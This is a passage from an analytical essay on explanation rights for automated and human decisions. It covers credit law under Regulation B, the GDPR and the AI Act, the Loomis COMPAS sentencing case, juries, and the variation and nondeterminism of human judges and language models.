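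Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it no longer has current advice from the bureau on how those rules apply to complex models. The withdrawal may be temporary. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the official notice, in which the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised to keep reviewing the documents. The NCLC (2025), which publishes guidance for consumer lawyers, has explained how those lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

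### The European rule and the SCHUFA case

European data protection law treats decisions differently depending on how they are made. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must still have safeguards, including the right to get a human involved, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

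These rights would be easy to avoid if a company could say that its software only produced a number and someone else made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

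SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions. A German data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU held that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, banks refused loans to almost all applicants with low scores.

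The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. In that case, the woman could not demand the details of her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank would owe her an explanation if its refusal was automated, but it generally would not have those details.

The ruling did not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to decide whether a German statute authorised SCHUFA's scoring. According to a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), whether a score could count as a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A lender that often departs from a score could therefore argue that the ruling does not cover its case.

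### What makes an explanation meaningful

In a later case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

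An Austrian court had already ruled that this was not enough, but CK could not get the ruling enforced. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

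CK had good reason to want to check it. The information she had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment the phone company used had led to a refusal. An explanation was no help to her if it described a different calculation from the one behind that refusal.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company had to explain them concisely and in plain language. If the two assessments really differed, it also had to explain why. The ruling settles much of the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

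Under the ruling, a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complicated formula or a description of every step, because the applicant would not understand it. It also cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, but left that judgement to the Austrian court.

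In the loan example, the bank could send the applicant the points table, but this may not tell her clearly what mattered. It could instead explain that it scored her on her payment record, credit use, time at her address and in her job, and recent applications, and that she got 110 points when she needed 120. It could add that she would have passed if she had been using less than 60% of her credit limit. She could understand this explanation and use it to challenge the decision. She would also learn more from it than from an American notice, which might give only "length of residence" and "late payments" as reasons.

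The CJEU held that a company wanting to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Even if CK never saw the formula, the authority or court could compare it with Dun & Bradstreet's explanation.

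### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, even when a decision is not solely automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

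Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions. Article 86 could therefore cover a loan officer who considers an AI system's score and then decides for himself. The bank would have to explain the part the score played and the main elements of the decision, which may include the officer's own reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, though, the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A simple points table may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

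It is not entirely clear when she can start using this right. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but that three sections of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the postponed parts, so on the face of it, the right already applies.

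Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that its scoring system will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted applicants to wait.

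The reasons for the delay give her some support. In the preamble to the Omnibus, available on EUR-Lex, legislators cite missing technical standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities. A developer may need these to certify a system, but a bank doesn't need them to tell a customer what part a score played in its decision. But this argument rests on the law's purpose, and a court could give more weight to the definition.

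The Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Commission proposed a change to it in November 2025, in a separate part of the same reform package. The change would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A bank could then defend an automatic refusal more easily under the contract exception.

### Does a human signature make a difference?

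Taken together, these rules give a refused applicant different rights depending on how the bank decided.

| Who refused the loan | Regulation B | GDPR | Article 86, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer without a score | Principal reasons | Access to her data, but no special duty to explain the decision | No right to an explanation |
| A program alone | Principal reasons | An explanation, human involvement and a chance to contest the decision | An explanation, unless other EU law already provides it |
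| An officer using an AI score | Principal reasons from one or both stages | The extra rights if the score largely determines the decision | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision |

One objection to the GDPR's approach is that it rewards companies for adding a human signature. For example, two banks might each get 1,000 applications with low scores. One bank's program refuses them all. At the other bank, an employee spends ten seconds on each application and changes four of the refusals to approvals. If this brief review took the other 996 decisions outside Article 22, those applicants would lose their special right to an explanation.

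The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder when the score comes from an outside agency, because the outcome depends on how strongly the bank relies on that score. Whether the same reasoning fully covers a bank that calculates its own scores is less certain, since the CJEU emphasised the gap that arises when three parties are involved. Hamburg's data protection authority took a broad view. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that it saw a similarity between credit agencies and AI systems that do preparatory work for a decision.

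But this test also has an awkward result. If employees at the second bank overturned 300 of the 1,000 refusals, the score would no longer lead to refusal in almost all cases. The other 700 applicants might then have a weaker claim to an explanation, even if the bank refused most of them for exactly the reasons the program had found. It would be better to base the test on the part the score played in each person's refusal, as Regulation B and Article 86 do.

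Defenders of the European approach can say that the law also constrains human decisions. The loan officer must obey laws against discrimination, and the GDPR requires the bank to keep accurate personal data and give the applicant access to it. These duties are useful, but they do not necessarily give her the reason for the refusal. She could learn from her file that the bank had recorded eight months at her address without learning that the officer had refused her because of it.

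The CJEU also defends the difference by arguing that automated processing creates particular risks to people's rights, including errors and discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion or health. A loan officer can discriminate too, so the possibility of discrimination doesn't explain the difference. A stronger argument is that a faulty program can treat everyone in the same wrong way, and the people it refuses cannot see this from their own cases. That is a good reason for extra checks on programs, but not for letting an officer refuse a loan without saying why.

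There is also a practical reason to require more of a program. The bank can quickly and accurately calculate what would have changed its score, while an officer can only guess what would have changed his mind. A lender could reasonably be required to give principal reasons in every case, and a tested counterfactual whenever it used a score. The American rule shows that it is workable to require reasons from officers, but it requires too little of a bank that knows exactly how many points the applicant lost and where.

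A human officer can still help her for reasons unrelated to explanation. The points table gives her 5 points because she moved eight months ago. She could tell an officer that she had lived at her previous address for nine years and moved only because her landlord sold the building. The officer can take this into account, but the program can't unless there is a place to enter it. If he still refuses, she will need to know whether he gave her new information any weight, which the original explanation of her score doesn't cover.

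## A criminal sentence: judges, juries and risk scores

A judge has to explain a sentence more fully than a lender has to explain refusing a loan, and a higher court can overturn a sentence given without reasons. Many juries give only a verdict. In parts of the United States, judges also receive computer-generated scores of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the maker of one widely used program keeps its method secret.

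### The scores and the secret formula

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

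Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program from the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The scores show how people with similar histories tend to behave and do not measure how likely this particular person is to reoffend.

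Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history and the scores suggested an extremely high risk. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

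Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He could not see how COMPAS turned these answers into scores, because Northpointe treats that as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men.

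The court replied that Loomis had been able to check the answers. If the list had wrongly shown 12 arrests instead of 2, he could have corrected it. But unlike the applicant with the bank's points table, he could not have found out whether the correction would reduce a score of 9 to 8 or to 3. In any case, his lawyers had written in their *Reply Brief* (2015) that inaccurate information about him was not the issue. They objected to the use of COMPAS at any sentencing.

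### What the court allowed

Loomis compared his case to one in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the scores. However, neither of them could check the formula for mistakes.

The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

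- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
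- Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups matters because a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

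These warnings call for caution but don't specify how much. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about scores for minority offenders can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the scores on the record. She also wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked, got few answers, and then refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

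The secrecy probably added little accuracy. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed just as well as COMPAS, and a rule that simple could be printed in the report.

### Would the sentence have been the same?

At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given them little or no weight. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But he was guessing what he would have done without the scores, and he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Studies of how accurately stockbrokers and doctors describe their own judgements give little reason to accept such a statement without other evidence. If a program had set the sentence using the scores and everything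 else, the state could have rerun it without the scores to see whether the sentence changed.

The case also gives judges a reason to keep quiet about risk scores. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge influenced by the scores may therefore be safer on appeal if he doesn't mention them.

### What people have to tell a defendant

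Wisconsin judges must state which factors they considered and how these affected the sentence. But appeals courts start from a "strong presumption" that the sentence is reasonable, partly because the sentencing judge saw the defendant in person. A defendant who thinks the judge relied on something improper must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Appeal courts are also reluctant to question whom a judge believed. Loomis said he had only driven the car after the shooting. The judge found this "inconsistent with the facts" and gave more weight to the prosecutors' version. The Supreme Court did not overturn his finding because he had weighed the facts and applied the right legal standards.

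In an earlier Wisconsin case, a judge criticised a defendant named Harris for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. Harris argued that the judge was punishing him for being a stay-at-home father. The state Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Harris was not his daughter's main carer and the judge's remarks were reasonably connected to proper sentencing factors. The remarks could therefore help to justify the sentence, but the ruling doesn't show whether the judge would have been as hard on an unemployed mother.

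Juries usually explain far less than judges do. According to Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours*, revealing the reasons behind a British jury's verdict has been an offence for centuries.

| Who decides or advises | What a defendant can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The factors in the sentence, and what the judge thinks happened | The exact weight of each factor, and influences the judge did not notice or mention |
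| Jury that gives no reasons | The verdict, and the judge's directions and questions to the jury | Which evidence convinced the jurors, and whether they all had the same reasons |
| COMPAS | The scores, and the answers about the defendant's past | The weight of each answer, and what would have changed the scores |

### How a trial can make up for missing reasons

A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet in the trial over the murder of the politician André Cools. The jurors answered yes to four questions about him and gave no reasons. When he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, several governments worried that every jury in Europe might have to explain its verdict. The British government argued that its juries did not need to give reasons because their verdicts followed a detailed summing-up by the judge, the Law Gazette reports.

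In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights did not require juries to give reasons, but it held that a trial must have enough safeguards to prevent arbitrariness and to let the accused "understand the reasons for his conviction" (quoted in a dissent in a later case, available on Lexploria). These safeguards can include directions from the judge on the law or the evidence, and precise questions for the jury. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* adds that the questions should distinguish each defendant from the others, and that a right of appeal is also a safeguard.

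Asking a jury specific questions can reveal a lot about its reasons. A defendant learns nothing about those reasons if the jury says only that he is guilty of murder. If it also answers yes to separate questions about whether he drove the gunman to the house, knew about the gun and expected the gunman to use it, he learns what the jurors thought he did, but not which witness convinced them.

Taxquet's trial lacked sufficient safeguards, and the court ordered Belgium to pay him €4,000. Belgian law now provides for juries to explain their convictions, according to The Brussels Times' *3 sentences for Belgium after failing to motivate verdicts*.

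But explanations written for a jury may not be faithful. In a separate opinion available on Lexploria, Judge Sverre Jebens doubted that reasons supplied with the help of judges who took no part in the deliberations would reflect what the jurors thought. Such a judge is in a similar position to an explanation tool like LIME, which finds reasons that fit a result it did not produce.

Courts tolerate unexplained decisions even about murder, as supporters of equal treatment could point out, but the Strasbourg court did so only where something else helped the accused to understand the verdict. The Wisconsin court did something similar for an unexplained score by requiring the judge to give independent reasons for the sentence. That safeguard depends on the judge accurately describing how much the score influenced him.

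### Maclure on minds and institutions

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that the double standard argument is wrong to compare the opacity of a neural network with that of a single human mind. Societies know that individual minds are limited, so they surround important decisions with institutions that make up for it. A judge has to publish reasons, other lawyers criticise them, and a panel of judges can reverse the decision on appeal. Maclure thinks organisations that automate important decisions should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify them.

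Zerilli and colleagues think that such checks are narrower than people suppose, and Wisconsin law partly supports this view. An appeal court asks whether the judge gave acceptable reasons within his discretion, not whether it would have imposed the same sentence. It never heard the witnesses, so it can do little if the judge believed the wrong one. It also cannot review an influence that does not appear in the record.

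A narrow check can still be useful. Taxquet won his case, and Belgium changed its law. In *Loomis*, the justices could not find out how COMPAS worked, but Abrahamson said so in a published opinion.

Maclure's point is therefore a good reason to reject the comparison with a lone mind. It doesn't justify permanently demanding more of machines, because, as he accepts, institutions can also help with the opacity of AI. A state could have independent experts examine a risk program every year and let defendants appeal against its scores. But the state should not replace a judge with a program and drop the appeals and published reasons that made the judge's opacity tolerable.

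### Lazar on the power behind the score

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of minds. Someone has power over others if they can shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs without those people being able to do the same in return. They govern if they settle, carry out and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Lazar argues as follows:

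1. Governing power conflicts with individual freedom, equality and collective self-government unless those who hold it use legitimate procedures and have proper authority.
2. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether this is so.
3. They can do so only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.

This applies even when people use their power for good ends. It also makes explanation a duty to the whole political community, not only to the defendant.

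COMPAS is one of Lazar's examples. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many parts of the United States only through lawmaking or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive could influence them by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness rather than another.

A risk score can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. The Wisconsin court cited an analysis of about 10,000 Florida defendants, which concluded that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher-risk by COMPAS. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The following invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people show how the measures can disagree.

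| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 |
| High score and reoffended | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Low score | 500 | 800 |
| Low score and reoffended | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Did not reoffend but had a high score | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

In each group, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, so a high score means the same thing in both. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to have had a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, engineers generally can't make an imperfect score equal on both measures, so somebody has to choose between them.

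If Lazar is right, citizens are entitled to know who chose and why. For that, they need to know the program's aims, its results for different groups and who is responsible, more than they need its weights. Loomis, however, needs to know what raised his own scores. Lazar holds that a good explanation depends on what its audience wants to do with it and what they can understand.

The argument applies to judges and legislators as well, so it does not impose a double standard. It is harder to apply to juries. Citizens can know how courts select and direct juries without knowing why a particular jury convicted someone, and that may be enough to judge whether the system is legitimate. If so, a public account of how COMPAS works might also be enough for citizens, without an explanation of every score, but Northpointe's secrecy prevented even a public account.

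### Keeping the human duty to give reasons

Public officials in much of Europe must give the legal basis for their decisions. In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt propose keeping this duty unchanged when officials use AI. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they point out that nobody asks officials how their brains work. The law requires reasons that let the citizen reapply, complain or appeal. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, and citizens could question it in ordinary language.

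They suggest a variant of Turing's imitation game to check that AI meets the human standard. A caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official then finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which of them wrote it, and the program learns from the result.

This procedure tests how well a draft justifies a decision, not whether it accurately explains what produced the decision. Suppose a program rejects a claim for housing benefit because of the claimant's postcode, but its draft gives an income above the limit as the reason. If her income really is above the limit, she was not entitled to the benefit anyway, and the false explanation does her little harm. An appeal can establish whether the stated ground is correct.

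Sentencing is different because the law often allows a range of outcomes. A judge could justify four years or six equally well, so the written justification cannot show why the judge chose one over the other. If a program learned to write convincing drafts, an improper influence could be very hard to detect.

The human duty is also stricter than the proposal suggests, at least in Wisconsin, where a judge must not rely on a defendant's race or gender, even if the judge's stated reasons are good. Defendants can rarely prove that a judge relied on either. Part of the same duty would be easier to enforce for AI, because an agency could rerun its program with the claimant's sex changed and see whether the result differs.

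Slosser and his co-authors limit their proposal to routine decisions with many similar precedents, such as land use, consumer complaints and some benefits. They concede that citizens may not trust a machine's reasons even if they match an official's word for word. They also recognise that the proposal could entrench the vague explanations agencies give now.

### A model as appeal judge

If a language model decided a case itself, it could supply a legal opinion as well as a result. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided, based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. They found that sympathy swayed the human judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent. According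 to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o did so in over 90% of cases and law students in 85%.

On these two factors, the model's legal reasons would be a better guide to its decisions than a judge's. When GPT-4o cites precedent in an opinion, it is citing something that did change its rulings. A judge swayed by sympathy could write the same opinion and leave out the more important influence. However, the experiment involved one case and an older model, and it can't rule out other influences on GPT-4o that it didn't test.

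A judge who follows precedent more closely is not necessarily a better one. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) suggest that experienced judges may depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. The text is a summary that they had the language model Claude write and then lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Its answer mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

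The summary concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but an experiment that varied only the instructions can't show that. Other models respond to such influences when given a different role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models consider controversial criminal cases as jurors with varied profiles. The simulated jurors' early impressions tended to persist. Ideology and affinity with the defendant affected their decisions, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt him.

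The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. AI models and human judges had to work out which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached different results and sometimes made errors. Even so, Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives actually motivate its decisions. He also thinks that models have learned the "official story" in published opinions, without access to the motives and pressures behind them. If he is right, published opinions are a poor record of how judges decide, which weakens the claim that people explain themselves better than AI models do.

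### AI in judges' chambers

A defendant may not know whether a judge has used AI. In a March 2026 survey of American federal judges, reported in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, one in three respondents allowed or encouraged its use in their chambers, 20% formally banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a practice in which a language model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it.

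Some judges have disclosed that they used AI. Posner mentions an appeal judge who wrote in his opinion that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. But disclosure can bring criticism. After a trial judge in Texas told a newspaper that he had used AI in an election case, a federal appeals court warned in February 2026 that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). It was not certain that the trial judge had used AI in the case under appeal.

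Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more without always admitting it. A general warning does little about that, and may encourage judges to say less. Courts could require a judge who consults a model about a sentence to file the question, the answer and the model version with the case. The defence could then test the advice as the rejected job applicant could test hers, for example by having the question rerun without the defendant's neighbourhood. If the model then usually recommended a shorter sentence, the judge would have to explain why he had imposed the longer one.

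## The same case decided twice: variation, determinism and trust

If a judge asks a language model a question and a defence lawyer later runs the same question again, the answer may be different. Two judges may also decide the same case differently, and so may one judge on two different days. Writers have used such variation to argue both for replacing people with machines and for distrusting machines, so it matters how much people and machines each vary and what harm the variation does.

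### Two professionals and one file

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote up five realistic cases for the underwriters, who set premiums, and five for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing that anyone would compare the answers. The auditors then took pairs of employees and calculated the difference between their two figures as a percentage of the figures' average.

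Most executives expected a difference of 10% or less, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $10,500. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, as with $9,500 and $16,700. For the adjusters it was 43%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), 828 senior executives from various industries had a similar expectation, with a median guess of 10% for such expert judgements.

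Ten cases at one company don't show how noisy insurance is in general. But the method is easy to repeat elsewhere, because nobody needs to know the right premium to see that two underwriters disagree about it.

Real decisions can show the same thing if cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. The judges did not decide identical cases, but TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains, by comparing the courts to a drug trial, why the strict judge is unlikely to have had weaker ones. If a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge gets much the same mix, and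 large gaps must come from something else, such as the judges' own leanings. The argument depends on the assignment being random, which TRAC reports as a claim by the agency that runs the courts.

A Colombian refused by the strict judge might receive careful, sincere and even faithful reasons, but she would not learn from them that a judge down the corridor grants asylum to nearly nine in ten people from her country. In Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that noise is a statistical phenomenon, which nobody can identify in any particular judgement. A typical explanation standard, such as a rule that every refused applicant must get reasons, will therefore not expose noise, however well people follow it, unless somebody also compares the decisions.

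Rules can reduce the variation. After Congress created guidelines for federal sentences, the expected difference between two judges fell from 17% in 1986 and 1987 to 11% between 1988 and 1993, according to a study that Kahneman and colleagues cite. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Before then, a relatively harsh judge gave a defendant 2.8 months more than an average judge would have, and afterwards that difference doubled. Most judges preferred advisory guidelines. Many had complained that the guidelines kept them from properly considering the particular case.

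That complaint points to a gap in the definition of noise as unwanted variation. *Michigan Law Review*'s *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that Kahneman and colleagues never settle who decides what is unwanted, and asks why the lenient judges should count as the noisy ones. An audit can show that two judges disagree, but not which of them is right or whether one noticed something about the defendant that the other missed.

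### Bias, noise and averaging

Kahneman and colleagues separate two kinds of error with a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Suppose the right premium for a risk is $10,000 and four underwriters quote $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are −1, 1, 3 and 5. The average error is 2, so bias² is 4. The errors differ from that average by −3, −1, 1 and 3, so noise² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 9, the sum of bias² and noise².

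If an underwriter charges one client too much and the next too little, the formula counts both mistakes. It also treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad, which may suit an insurer but not a court that would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one.

If the company averages the four quotes, it charges $12,000, which is still $2,000 too high. Averaging n independent judgements divides noise² by n and leaves the bias unchanged. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said he would expect the average of 12 underwriters to eliminate the noise. In this example, it would cut noise² from 5 to about 0.4 rather than to zero, and bias² would stay at 4. The underwriters must also judge separately, because if they discuss the risk first and defer to the most senior person, they will all share her error.

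Another remedy is to replace human decision-makers with algorithms. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that algorithms eliminate noise, because an algorithm gives the same judgement each time unless it is changed. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) makes a similar case for using algorithms in government agencies. Sibony's claim is true of the bank's points table, which gives an applicant with the same record 110 points every time, but not of a language model that chooses its words partly by chance.

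### Temperature

When a language model chooses its next token, the temperature setting, T, controls how far the probabilities favour the token with the highest score, z:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose the haulage company asks a model for a one-word recommendation and the only words with a real chance are these three:

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
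| Reject | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Interview | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Hold | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1, two runs on the same CV would agree only 51% of the time, compared with 77% at 0.5. As the temperature gets closer to zero, the probability of the highest-scoring word gets closer to 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the highest-scoring word.

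*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but in some cases only 70% at temperature 1.

A lower temperature makes the model more consistent but no better at identifying who would make a good supervisor. Lowering it helps if this applicant should be rejected, but if she should be interviewed, it reduces her chance of an interview from 24% at a temperature of 1 to none at a temperature of zero.

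### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model doesn't choose its words at random, but it can still give different answers to the same question. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to rounding.

Computers store the numbers in a network with limited precision, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

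Thinking Machines found that when a language model produces an answer, the order of the sums varies with how busy the service is. A company that serves a model to the public handles many users' requests together in a batch, and to save time the software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes with demand. A rejected applicant's score can therefore shift very slightly because more people were using the model that afternoon. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a graphics chip does thousands of sums at once and its parts finish in an unpredictable order, but a chip running a language model gets exactly the same result if it repeats the same job on the same data.

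Whether such a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. It always produces the same output for the same batch of requests, but the haulage company controls only its own request, so the system looks random to the company.

The shift matters when two words have almost the same score. Thinking Machines asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Because each word depends on the ones before it, answers can diverge further after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where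 a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how other engineers built on this work in a widely used program that runs language models. The fix does not guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip.

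### Models that judge the same case again

Researchers often have one language model judge which of two other models gave the better answer. These judgments are easy to repeat, so they provide good evidence of how models decide the same case twice.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four models by requesting each verdict ten times at temperature zero, with versions fixed. On a set of 500 requests from real users, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. These figures average over easy and hard comparisons, and on the comparisons where Gemini gave differing verdicts, the rate was about 40%.

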